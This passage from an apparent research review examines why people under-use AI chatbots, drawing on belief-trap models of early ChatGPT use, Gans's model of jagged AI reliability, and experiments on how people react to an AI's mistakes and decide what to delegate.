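About 88% of the original sample never used ChatGPT in those six months. Some of them may have stayed away because they expected too little, and they are the people of most interest here, but the model was fitted only to people who had tried it. Ma and colleagues introduce the trap with someone who decides after a single try that ChatGPT is useless. Only 42 of the 1,386 people who tried it, or 3%, stopped after one recorded use. There is little sign that many early users dropped ChatGPT at once, although some others must have given up after opening several chats in a single sitting.

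Another difficulty is that the model assumes everyone starts with the same belief, regardless of age or education. Setting that belief at zero is harmless, because only differences in utility affect choices, but making it the same for everyone could distort the results. If older people were more sceptical at first and so used ChatGPT less, the model would tend to attribute their low use to ChatGPT being less useful to them. Some of the estimated differences in gains could therefore be differences in expectations, which are what a study of under-adoption is looking for.

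The model also assumes that people, like the short-sighted bookkeeper, never use ChatGPT just to find out how good it is. But many people must have tried it in early 2023 out of curiosity. In the model, someone who tested it for a week, learned what she wanted to know and went back to Google would look like someone who had expected a lot and been disappointed. Allowing for deliberate experiments wouldn't remove the trap, as the case of Rothschild's shopkeeper shows, but it would probably change how many people were trapped.

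The estimates also imply that most users started out expecting too much of ChatGPT. Four in five users belong to the first latent class, in which a person with the sample's average traits starts by choosing ChatGPT 35% of the time but would choose it only 18% of the time if fully informed. In the second class, the average person starts too low, at 26% instead of 44%. If the model is right, the typical early user corrected this error with use, while the minority who underrated ChatGPT learned slowly. The woman in the worked example is an extreme member of that minority.

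Ma and colleagues re-estimated the model in several ways and describe their findings as robust. The signs of the estimates mostly are. The speed of learning is not, as the results for the woman in the example show:

| Version of the estimates | Picks ChatGPT at first | Picks ChatGPT if fully informed | Weight of 300 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 26% | 75% | 71% |
| Only data from before GPT-4's launch in March 2023 | 18% | 67% | 62% |
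| Only searches for information, leaving out shopping and finding websites | 18% | 53% | 66% |
| Without the most active 1% of users | 21% | 63% | 26% |
| A different list of news outlets | 17% | 73% | 18% |
| A larger starting variance | 18% | 58% | 8% |

In every row, she uses ChatGPT much less than she would if she knew its true utility. But how much she learns from 300 uses ranges from almost nothing to most of what there is to know, depending on the version. Changing only the list of news outlets makes her signals about 11 times as variable. The second class contains about a fifth of users in every version, but the data apparently can't be used to distinguish people who learn slowly from people who hardly learn at all. The number of training uses needed to get someone out of the trap depends on how fast they learn, so the figure of 200 to 400 is very uncertain.

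Some of the differences between groups are also fragile. When Ma and colleagues entered age as a number instead of dividing people into three age groups, college-educated people no longer learned faster (estimate −0.024, standard error 0.038), and people who searched more in English became the slower learners. The finding that ChatGPT was more useful to men than to women, and to younger people than to older ones, held in every check.

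### Other evidence that the trap is real

Psychologists have observed a similar trap in the laboratory, where they control the payoffs and so know who is wrong. In *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning*, Hayes, Young and colleagues ran two studies with 324 people, who decided whether to approach or avoid members of different categories, knowing that approaching could bring a gain or a loss. Some people formed a false belief about which members were worth approaching, so they passed up options that would have brought a gain. Choosing between a chatbot and a search engine is more complicated, but the studies show that real people fall into this kind of trap, which Ma and colleagues could only simulate.

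Hayes and colleagues asked whether trapped people can escape by watching what someone else chooses. The users in Ma and colleagues' model have no friends or coworkers to watch, so the model may overestimate how long people stay trapped.

*How trust networks shape students' opinions* (2025) simulated students trying to work out how proficient an AI assistant is, and found that how much other people help depends on trust. Some of the students used the assistant, and the rest avoided it. They inferred its proficiency correctly when they were all allies, but only a minority did when they were all opponents. Most of the avoiders got it wrong and the users did better, in groups of both 10 and 200. The simulation included no data on actual students, but it suggests that a non-user surrounded by enthusiasts she distrusts may stay about as ignorant as one who knows no users.

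### How a sound belief goes out of date

Ma and colleagues assume that ChatGPT's usefulness to each person stays fixed. That was a tolerable simplification for six months, and the estimates from before GPT-4's launch agree in direction with the main ones, but the assumption doesn't hold over several years.

When Phan and colleagues released *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of hard questions from many disciplines, in January 2025, the best AI model scored 8%. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports a score of 53% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, even though the model refused to answer 9% of the questions. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 74.2% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The last score is not strictly comparable with the first because Fable 5.2 could use tools.

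Someone who asked the best model of early 2025 five typical questions from this test would have got five wrong answers about two times in three. She would have been right to conclude that AI couldn't answer such questions. With Fable 5.2 and its tools, she would get five wrong answers only about once in 900 attempts, so her opinion, though reasonable when she formed it, would now be out of date.

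The updating formulas make this worse. They give an experience from years ago the same weight as one from this morning, and the variance of the belief can only fall. For the user in the worked example, the first use gets a weight of 0.8%, but after 300 uses the next one gets only 0.24%. This is sensible if ChatGPT never changes, because she already knows it well, but she will take a very long time to notice if it has just improved. A better rule would add some variance back as time passes, so that old beliefs become less certain and new evidence counts for more.

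Noticing a change is a separate problem. *Learning to Detect Change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2013) describes the standard academic example, in which someone monitors the quality of a factory's output, and mentions that finance researchers have used the same idea to explain why share prices overreact or underreact to news. A factory inspector has new items to check, but someone who has stopped using chatbots can learn of an improvement only from other people, from the news or by trying again.

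After three useless answers, the bookkeeper gave the tool a 1.2% chance of being good and was right to quit. Suppose that two years later she has a trial and 20 further tasks ahead of her, and that good and bad tools still give useful answers at the same rates as before. The trial is worthwhile if the chance that the tool is good exceeds about 21%. She should therefore try again once she thinks there is at least a one in five chance that the developer has turned a bad tool into a good one. That depends mainly on how fast such tools improve at work like hers, and her old experience hardly matters.

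An exam score is a poor guide to that, because few people need help with questions as hard as those in Humanity's Last Exam, and a model can get much better at them without getting any better at matching invoices. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) expects Fable 5.2 to be no appreciable improvement on Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, for most purposes, including "a thousand household uses". The extra ability helps with difficult, complex or long tasks. Someone who gave up on chatbots in early 2023 therefore has a much better reason to try again than someone who found Opus 5.5 useless for household paperwork has to try Fable 5.2.

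## A model of AI that is reliable on some tasks and not on others

Ma and colleagues modeled ChatGPT as having one true level of usefulness for each person and treated variation around that level as noise. But some of that variation may follow a pattern. Every month, a chatbot might match one supplier's invoices correctly and another's incorrectly because the second supplier leaves out the dates. A bookkeeper who knew this would use the chatbot for the first supplier's invoices and match the second's by hand.

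An AI's performance is jagged when it does well on some tasks and badly on others that look similar. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes the experiment that introduced the term "jagged frontier", which involved 758 consultants. Those given an AI did much better than those without one on tasks within the AI's abilities, but worse on a similarly hard task outside them.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) analyzes how an AI's uneven reliability across tasks affects adoption. In the model, people may know exactly how good an AI is on average, but they can't tell which tasks it is good at.

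### A bridge with short and long spans

Gans begins by comparing AI to a bridge made of planks resting on pylons. The pylons represent tasks the AI gets exactly right, and the planks represent its guesses in between. Only the long planks sag. The spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, averaging 5 metres.

Someone walking across the bridge spends 2 of every 10 metres on a short span and 8 on a long one, so the span beneath her averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres over the walk. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Choosing a random point on the bridge instead of a random span makes a long span more likely, because long spans cover more of the bridge. Similarly, more bus passengers arrive during the long gaps between buses than during the short ones.

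Suppose the walker will cross only if the span beneath her, averaged over the length of her walk, is less than 6 metres. With equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans, an engineer who averaged the spans would get 5 metres and tell her that the bridge passes. She would be right to refuse, because she spends 80% of her walk on the long spans and her average is 6.8 metres. If the engineer doubled the number of pylons, the spans would shrink to 1 and 4 metres and her average would fall to 3.4, so she would cross, though she would still spend 80% of her walk on the long spans. An AI can likewise improve everywhere while its weak areas remain just as bad relative to its average.

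### The rule for adoption

In the full model, tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI gets some of them exactly right. These known points fall at random, with an average of λ per unit of length, so the average gap between neighbours is 1/λ. Each task's correct answer is a number, and the answers wander unpredictably along the line. Between two known points, the AI can do no better than draw a straight line from one answer to the other. At a distance d from one end of a gap of length X, its expected squared error is

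error = d(X − d)/X

The error is zero at either end of the gap and largest, at X/4, in the middle.

A user who relies on the AI for a task gains 1 − error/q compared with managing without it, where q is her tolerance for error. She gains 1 from a perfect answer and nothing from an answer whose error equals q. Her tolerance is higher when mistakes do less harm or are easier to catch.

The average error she meets follows in three steps:

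1. Within a gap of length X, the error averages X/6.
2. The gap around a randomly chosen task has an average length of 2/λ. That is twice the average gap, because of the inspection paradox. (The general formula is the average squared gap divided by the average gap, which for the bridge is 34/5 = 6.8.)
3. Multiplying 2/λ by 1/6 gives an average error of 1/(3λ).

If she can't tell good tasks from bad ones, she gains an average of 1 − 1/(3λq) per task by relying on the AI, so she should adopt it only if q is at least 1/(3λ). Gans writes this condition as R ≥ 1, where R = 3λq is her tolerance divided by the average error.

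If λ = 2 and q = 0.1, the average error is about 0.167, so R is 0.6, and using the AI for everything yields 1 − 1/0.6, or about −0.67 per task. If a perfect answer would save the bookkeeper ten minutes, she would lose nearly seven minutes per task. She therefore does not use the AI and gains nothing.

She would make this choice even though the AI is worth using throughout most of the gaps. With these numbers, those are the gaps shorter than 0.4, which make up 55% of all gaps but contain only 19% of her tasks.

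### The value of knowing where it works

If she can see how large the error will be before she decides whether to rely on the AI, she uses it only when the error is below 0.1, which is true of about 41% of her tasks. She gains an average of 0.52 on those tasks and avoids the rest, where she would have lost about 1.50 each. Averaged over all tasks, she gains 0.21 per task, or about two minutes for the bookkeeper. The uninformed user gains nothing, so lacking this information leaves her 0.21 per task worse off.

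Gans's own "cost of blindness" is 0.88 in this case, because it compares the informed user with someone who relies on the AI for everything. That comparison fits an employee whose manager requires her to use the AI. A consumer can choose not to use it, so 0.21 is the better figure for her.

The uninformed user under-uses the AI in the sense that she would gain from using it on four tasks in ten. Her refusal is still reasonable, because she doesn't expect less of the AI than the evidence warrants. She needs facts about particular tasks, since a higher opinion of the AI overall would hurt her. If an advertisement persuaded her that λ was 4, she would start using the AI for everything and lose 0.67 per task.

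A benchmark score could mislead her in the same way. If a test samples each gap equally often, regardless of how many tasks the gap contains, the average error on the test is 1/(6λ), or about 0.083, which is below her tolerance. If she trusts the score, she expects to gain 0.17 per task but loses 0.67. Uneven reliability can keep cautious people away from a useful AI, but it can also lead people who trust average scores to over-adopt it.

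Suppose she knows only the length of the gap around each task, meaning roughly how well the AI covers that kind of work, but not where in the gap the task falls. She would rely on the AI in gaps of up to 0.6, which contain 34% of her tasks, and gain 0.14 per task, nearly two thirds of what perfect information would bring. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, recommends that AI providers report performance by category of task. The calculation suggests that such reports could be useful even if the categories were fairly crude.

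### When a better AI changes nothing

Gans represents a better AI as one with more known points (a higher λ). The next table shows the user's average gain per task as the AI improves, with her tolerance held at 0.1.

| λ | R | If she used the AI for everything | What the uninformed user gets | What the informed user gets | Cost of not knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.67 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
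| 3 | 0.9 | −0.11 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.03 |

When λ rises from 2 to 3, the AI gets better at nearly every task. The uninformed user gains nothing because she still has good reason not to use it, while the informed user already benefits because more of her tasks become worth delegating. Reliability cues and better AI are therefore complements below the threshold, since a user needs the cues to benefit from the improvement.

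Above the threshold, improving the AI and knowing where it fails become substitutes. Going from λ = 4 to λ = 8 is worth 0.42 per task to the uninformed user but only 0.22 to the informed one, who was already avoiding most of the tasks where the AI improves. By λ = 8, knowing where the AI fails adds almost no value.

The loss from not knowing peaks at about 0.34, at the threshold. If AI keeps improving, people who avoid it therefore lose more and more until they start using it. After that, information about individual tasks matters less with each release. Someone who faces the same choice when mistakes are more serious has a lower q and starts using AI later.

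Developers could also get her past the threshold by spacing the known points more evenly. If all gaps were equal and λ stayed at 2, her average error would halve to 0.083, and she could gain 0.17 per task by using the AI for everything. Gans shows that the best place for one more known point is the middle of the longest gap. Putting it there earns no extra credit on a test that samples each gap equally, so a developer who wants a high score has little reason to do it.

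Many AI systems now offer a slower "reasoning" mode, which takes more time or money per task and makes fewer mistakes. Suppose this mode costs an extra 0.2 per task and its error never exceeds 0.1, however hard the task. In Gans's formula, an ordinary error of v then becomes 0.1v/(v + 0.1). With λ = 2, the average error falls from 0.167 to less than 0.063. A user who always chose the slow mode would gain at least 0.17 per task after subtracting the extra cost, without knowing where the AI is weak. These costs are invented, but they show how a person who rightly rejects the quick version of a product could be wrong to reject the slow one.

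### Learning the map

Most users have to find out for themselves where an AI works. Gans assumes that they treat similar tasks as having similar error, so each result teaches them about the tasks nearby. If the bookkeeper tests the chatbot where she is least sure of it, her greatest remaining uncertainty after t tests is at most roughly

4 × (noise in each test) × (the most that t tests could reveal) ÷ t

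How fast this limit falls depends on how many ways tasks can differ. When reliability changes sharply from task to task, halving the limit takes about 4 times as many tests if tasks differ in one way, and about 64 times as many if they differ in five. So someone might learn to use an AI for one standard form within a week and still be guessing about open-ended questions a year later.

The formula sets an upper bound on the user's remaining uncertainty, so she might learn much faster than it guarantees. Gans calls this result a "speed limit on mastery", but a speed limit would require a lower bound. The formula also measures how unsure she feels, so she can become confident and still be mistaken if she is wrong about which tasks are similar.

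A bigger obstacle is that people usually use an AI where they already trust it, instead of testing it where they are least sure of it. Suppose the bookkeeper relies on the chatbot only if her best estimate of its error, plus twice her uncertainty, is at most 0.1. For emails to clients, her estimate is 0.03 and her uncertainty is 0.02, for a total of 0.07, so she uses it. For invoices, the figures are 0.08 and 0.03, for a total of 0.14, so she does them by hand, even though her best estimate implies that she would gain 0.2 per task by using the chatbot.

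The developer then releases a version whose error on invoices is only 0.02. The bookkeeper would now gain 0.8 per task by using it, but she keeps doing the invoices by hand indefinitely. She still uses the chatbot for emails, but she thinks they are too different from invoices for her to learn anything about its accuracy on invoices that way. Gans calls this the abstention trap. Unlike the trapped users Ma and colleagues describe, who rarely open ChatGPT, the bookkeeper can be in an abstention trap while using a chatbot every day.

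Whether she stays in the trap depends on how far she generalises from one task to another. If she thinks payment reminders are much like emails, a surprisingly good email from the chatbot also raises her opinion of its ability to write reminders. Once she trusts it with reminders, she may learn something about how well it would handle invoices. People can therefore discover improvements one task at a time when the tasks are similar to what they already do, but they miss improvements on very different tasks.

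Gans assumes that new versions never get worse at anything, which isolates the effect of missing information. Real updates can make an AI worse at some tasks, and users who fear this have another reason to stick to what they have checked.

*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes the same lack of feedback, noting that people typically see whether an AI was right only when they follow its recommendation, and that their learning may not keep up with the AI's progress. In a workplace study, *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), participants had trouble discovering new uses for generative AI without outside support, and time pressure made it hard to keep exploring. This fits the trap but doesn't show that the undiscovered uses would have been worth the effort.

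*Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) describes a shared task in which participants chose their own role and the AI's on each move. It reports that some participants deliberately tested the AI on moves that seemed obvious before deciding how to use it later. The bookkeeper could similarly test the chatbot on last month's invoices, which she has already matched. If it made a mistake, she would lose only the few minutes the test took.

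Gans's proof of the trap assumes that after an update people get feedback only on tasks they hand over to the AI. This is a serious weakness in the argument, because many household and office tasks leave finished examples that people can use to test an AI without relying on it. People who stay trapped in such cases either haven't thought of testing or don't think it's worth the time.

### How well the model fits actual users

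In Gans's model, tasks arrive at random, but people choose what to ask. The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of the tasks, in hours of human work, that an AI can complete half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this length was about 2 hours on METR's fixed set of tasks. In *New building blocks for understanding AI use*, Anthropic (2026) estimated about 19 hours for the tasks people brought to its Claude chatbot. According to Anthropic, the second figure is higher because users bring tasks they are more confident will work, and because they break long tasks into steps and correct Claude along the way.

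The two figures aren't closely comparable, because Claude itself judged whether the chatbot conversations had succeeded. Even so, the gap is large, and it suggests that users have at least a rough idea of which tasks the AI does well and can divide other tasks into parts that are closer to those.

The choice of tasks also undermines the use of the inspection paradox. In the bridge, the AI's weak areas contain the most tasks because long gaps take up more room, but real developers have good reason to work hardest on the tasks their customers do most. Gans states in the working paper that a system does worse in use than on a benchmark exactly when the tasks an organisation uses most are those the system handles worst. Where the opposite holds, the benchmark understates how well the AI will work for its users, and people who trust the score may avoid it for no good reason.

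Some information about where AI is reliable is also public. The Irish Times' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026) explains that companies train AI systems by letting them practise on problems with clear right answers, which works well for mathematics and programming but less well for creative writing. Anyone who has read this can guess better than chance where an AI will do well. Gans, whom the newspaper quotes, warns that the problems "can come from anywhere". These claims can both be true because the bookkeeper may know that AI is good at arithmetic but not which supplier's invoices it will misread.

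Checking the AI's work may solve much of her problem. When she can compare a matched invoice with the bank statement in seconds, mistakes do her little harm and her tolerance is high. With λ = 2, she would use the AI for everything once q passed 0.167. She could also run every task through the AI and discard the bad results after looking at them. This is worthwhile if looking at a result shows how reliable it is and uses up less than 0.21 per task, which is about two minutes if a perfect answer saves ten.

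Gans's condition for checking to be worthwhile is much looser, allowing a cost of up to 0.88, because it compares checking with relying on the AI unchecked. A five-minute check would meet this condition, even though the bookkeeper would lose 0.29 per task and do better without the AI.

AI output isn't always that easy to check. Murray, writing for the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes AI that generates thousands of lines of code in minutes, more than anyone can realistically review, so the code often ships without a full review. Long reports and legal research are similarly hard to check. The model probably applies better to these tasks than to household chores whose results are easy to inspect.

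If it matters that users learn which tasks AI does reliably, experienced users should do better than new ones. In *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) used conversations from February 2026 to compare people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-term users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The difference was about 3 points among people doing the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 with further controls for factors such as country and the version of Claude. So most of their advantage seems to come from something other than choosing easier tasks, such as asking better questions.

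Long-standing users also spread their use slightly more widely. The ten most common tasks made up 20.7% of their use, compared with 22.2% for newer users. This is mild evidence against the idea that people settle into a few safe uses. But people who signed up early may always have been more skilled or curious, and those who gave up are missing from the data. Anthropic did not follow the same people over time, and Claude again judged what counted as success.

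No one has estimated λ or q for a real AI and its users, and the model contains no data, so it can't show how many people are below the threshold or how much time they lose per task. It also doesn't specify how people decide which tasks are similar. If the bookkeeper judges an AI as she would a new assistant, one mistake on an easy task could stop her from using it for harder tasks that it does well.

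## Experiments on what people conclude from an AI's mistakes

Using a chatbot more often could improve the bookkeeper's low opinion of chatbots, but it could also lower that opinion further. If the chatbot gets a simple sum wrong, she may give up on using it for harder work that it does well.

In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. According to *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, they found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were especially reluctant to rely on it, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. Other researchers have since found cases where people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) propose that people judge an AI by what is hard for humans, which could explain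 both reactions.

### Why failing an easy task looks worse

Suppose an employer thinks a new assistant is equally likely to be capable or weak. The next table uses invented success rates and Bayes' rule to show how one result would change her estimate.

| What the assistant does | Chance if able | Chance if weak | Employer's new estimate that the assistant is able |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy task | 4% | 20% | 17% |
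| Fails a hard task | 40% | 80% | 33% |
| Completes an easy task | 96% | 80% | 55% |
| Completes a hard task | 60% | 20% | 75% |

These conclusions are sensible for a person, but if an AI's mistakes are unrelated to what humans find hard, failing an easy task is no worse a sign than failing a hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux call the habit of judging AI by human standards of difficulty "human projection".

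The researchers tested for this with 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82% correctly and failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty. Newer models are much better at school mathematics, but the experiment measured people's expectations. The researchers paid 911 people for accurate predictions of ChatGPT's results. On average, they gave it about a 90% chance of correctly answering the questions that humans found easiest and 65% for the hardest, so they overestimated it on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones.

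Participants then saw ChatGPT get one question right or wrong and re-estimated its chances of answering another correctly. By the paper's estimates, getting one of the easiest questions wrong lowered their expectations by about 5 percentage points more than getting one of the hardest wrong. Getting one of the hardest right raised them by about 13 points more than getting one of the easiest right. Judging AI by human standards can therefore make people too optimistic as well as too pessimistic, and in this experiment success on hard questions had the larger effect.

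### Using AI for everything or for nothing

Someone who fully projects human difficulty onto an AI thinks it has a single level of ability. If it beats people at hard tasks, she assumes it beats them at easy ones too, so she uses it for everything or for nothing. If she uses it for nothing, she can get stuck in a belief trap. Dreyfuss and Raux also show that if the AI gradually improves, she will adopt it too late and then use it for too much.

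An experiment with 117 people tested part of this theory. In each of 60 rounds, participants gave a mathematics question to either a random person or an AI, and saw whether the answer was right. People got 78% of the grade-school questions right and 23% of the high-school ones, while the AI got 66% of both. Participants then chose who would answer ten more questions of each kind. Giving the grade-school questions to people and the high-school ones to the AI was the best plan, with an average of 14.4 right answers out of 20. Using the AI for everything would average 13.2, and using people for everything 10.1.

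Half of the participants saw the AI presented as "Morgan", with a human-like logo, and the other half saw it presented as a "black box". The share who used the AI for everything was 34% with Morgan and 15% with the black box, while the share who chose the best plan was 55% with Morgan and 73% with the black box. An earlier version of the experiment, which didn't tell participants the school level of the questions, also found that fewer people used the black box for everything, but it found no increase in the share choosing the best plan.

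Most participants divided the work, which nobody would have done if everyone fully projected human difficulty onto the AI. After 60 results, they had largely learned what the AI was good at, and only about one in nine in each group failed to use it for the hard questions. This doesn't mean under-adoption is rare elsewhere, because Dreyfuss and Raux chose the success rates to make over-adoption as likely as possible.

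### A parenting chatbot's strange mistakes

Their field experiment is more directly relevant to under-adoption. It used Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData that matches each question to an answer in a library checked by staff. When Dewey makes a mistake, it gives a good answer to a different question from the one the user asked.

Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current and expectant parents five real exchanges with Dewey. The first three answers were useful and the last two were useless. Half the parents saw mistakes that a person might make, such as advice on where to install a car seat when someone had asked which brand to buy. The other half saw stranger mistakes, such as advice on brands of baby food in reply to that question. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer equally useless.

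Participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more after the strange mistakes than after the understandable ones. At the end, everyone chose between a link to Dewey and a link to a collection of parenting articles. Dewey was chosen by 39% of those who had seen strange mistakes and 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15 people) used Dewey. Because these numbers are so small, the effect on use is much less certain than the effect on which link people chose.

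The five exchanges made Dewey look worse than it was, since two of the five answers were useless, while parents rated a large majority of its answers as highly useful. But the experiment doesn't show that the people put off by these exchanges lost anything. They got free access to more than 500 articles instead, and nobody measured whether Dewey or the articles would have helped them more.

Dreyfuss and Raux allow that projecting human difficulty onto an AI may be reasonable. Someone who knows little about an AI may learn faster by treating it like a person than by judging each task separately. How well this works depends on how closely the AI's strengths resemble a person's.

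### What one answer suggests about another

A mistake does more damage if the user thinks it is relevant to many other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how seeing an AI answer one question changes a person's expectations about another, which they call the human generalization function. Participants estimated the chance that an AI would get a question right, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task.

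For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model on the judgements to predict which pairs would change people's minds. It predicted a 46% chance that people would revise their expectations after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, people are unlikely to change their view of how an AI will do on a difficult chemistry question after it gets a basic question about colour right, but they are more likely to do so if it gets the colour question wrong. These figures describe how often people change their minds, not how much.

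The same paper gives an example in which a more capable AI is less useful. One AI can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who correctly works out the first AI's limits gives it only arithmetic, and it makes no mistakes. If she sees the second AI do multivariable calculus and assumes it can do all mathematics, she also gives it single-variable problems, which it gets wrong.

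Vafa and colleagues predicted what people would expect of eight models, then compared how well each model fitted those expectations. GPT-4 fitted them best when right and wrong answers mattered equally, but worst when mistakes were so serious that a user would need to be 99% sure before relying on the AI. The differences in the second case were tiny, with GPT-4 scoring 0.379 and the best model 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1. All eight models are now old. The risk in this result is over-adoption, because people trust a capable AI on questions it gets wrong.

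### Bids for a tool that makes mistakes

People can think less of an AI without changing what they do. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured how much people would pay to use an AI tool after watching it fail.

In one experiment, 577 US adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. The tool made one, three or five errors, depending on the group. In half of the groups, the errors were on the simplest diagrams, and in the other half on the most complex. Participants earned $0.10 each time they correctly predicted whether the tool would succeed.

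Each participant then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. After each bid, the computer drew a random price. If the bid was at least as high as the price, the participant paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think using the tool is worth.

The last column of the next table shows the average value of using the tool once, assuming it succeeds as often as it did in the demonstration.

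| Errors in ten attempts | Mean bid | Average reward at the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

More errors led to lower bids, as Anthis and colleagues had predicted. But between one error and five, the mean bid fell by only 6 cents while the average reward fell by 20 cents, so people responded to the errors less than the success rates alone would justify.

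After one error, people bid 18 cents less than the average reward. This looks like under-adoption, but some participants may have bid low because they disliked gambling or doubted their ability to write the descriptions for the new diagrams, which they had to do themselves.

The mean bid was $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.161). Anthis and colleagues had expected the easy errors to lower bids more, and they concluded that people were not averse to uneven performance in this setting.

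### Why the results differ

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. In the mathematics experiment, a failure on an easy question lowered expectations of success by about 5 percentage points more than a failure on a hard one. With a reward of $0.50, that difference lowers the value of each use by only 2.5 cents. Anthis and colleagues planned their sample to detect a difference of about 5 cents, so they could easily have missed one this small.

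The bidding experiment also showed people the tool's successes. Someone who saw it fail the five simplest diagrams also saw it succeed on the five most complex ones. In the employer's table, failing an easy task divides by five the odds that the assistant is able, and completing a hard one triples them. If she sees both results, her estimate falls from 50% to 37.5%. It falls by the same amount if the assistant completes the easy task and fails the hard one.

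In the Rasch model, the simplest standard model for scoring exams, only the number of right answers matters when everyone gets the same questions. A participant who judged the tool as she would judge a person could therefore bid the same in either group, so the lack of a clear difference between the groups is weak evidence against human projection. The parents, by contrast, all saw the same three useful answers, so only the kind of mistake differed.

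Anthis and colleagues propose another explanation, based on two factors. "Alignment" is how well the pattern of an AI's errors matches what the user expected, and "clarity" is how certain the user is about what the AI can do. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, so its abilities are nothing like a person's, but people rely on it because they know exactly what it does.

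In the bidding experiment, errors on simple diagrams were unexpected but easy to notice, because participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty. Someone who spotted the pattern could pay for help with complex diagrams and ignore the tool for simple ones. A parent who asks about car seats and gets advice on baby food doesn't learn a rule like that. This explanation fits both results, but nobody has tested it by making the same errors harder to predict. The average bids also don't show whether participants bid more for the kind of diagram the tool had drawn well.

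Easy errors did have some effect. Participants rated how useful they expected AI to be, and these ratings changed significantly less favourably among those who had seen easy errors than among those who had seen hard ones. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, bids were also lower after five easy errors than after five hard ones. After five easy errors, these people bid 9 cents less than those who follow AI more closely. Anthis and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating. But the result is important for under-adoption because people who pay little attention to AI may be more like non-users than the other participants were.

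### Expectations that carry over to other tasks

Many people use one chatbot for different kinds of work, so a bad experience with one task may put them off using it for another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested this in a preregistered experiment at Delft and Göttingen. They asked 240 people to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures, with ten trials per task and the tasks in random order. A simulated AI was right in 30% of the grammar trials, 60% of the travel trials and 90% of the picture trials.

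On every trial, participants either did the task themselves or delegated it to the AI. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time. Unlike someone in a belief trap, they learned whether the AI was right even when they hadn't used it.

Participants who ended one task with a 10-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. At that rate, someone whose estimate fell by 40 points after a bad experience with grammar would start the next task with an estimate 12 to 16 points lower. Part of this link may exist because some people are more optimistic about AI in general. But the random order of the tasks partly guards against this problem, and the AI's actual accuracy in one task also predicted expectations in the next when the researchers left participants' earlier beliefs out of the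 analysis.

Biswas and colleagues treat starting afresh with each task as the rational benchmark, which seems too strict. If a chatbot gets most grammar corrections wrong, a user has some reason to doubt its travel plans too, because the same system produces both. Whether people carry over too much depends on how closely the AI's abilities are related. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) suggests that they do, since its participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they were not.

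Carry-over can also raise expectations. In Gans's example of uneven reliability, the bookkeeper learned nothing about invoices from using a chatbot for emails, because she thought the tasks were too different. If she instead reasoned like the participants in this experiment, good results with emails would make her somewhat more hopeful about invoices, perhaps enough to try the chatbot on them.

The experiment also measured how quickly people learn within a task. Biswas and colleagues asked participants beforehand what they would believe after one right or one wrong answer, and used these replies to calculate how much each later result should change their estimates under Bayes' rule. On average, people's estimates moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule implied. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few mistakes destroy people's trust in an algorithm, although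 an average over right and wrong answers could hide a stronger reaction to the wrong ones. When people learn slowly, one wrong answer from a good AI does less to lower their opinion of it, but someone who already has a low opinion needs more right answers to change her mind.

Participants delegated more when they thought the AI was accurate, and less when they were confident in their own ability. This supports the idea that correcting a person's beliefs would change what they do, which is one of the conditions for blaming low use on poor information. However, participants could delegate with a single click, without paying for a subscription, sharing private documents or checking the AI's work.

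### Feedback that helps people learn

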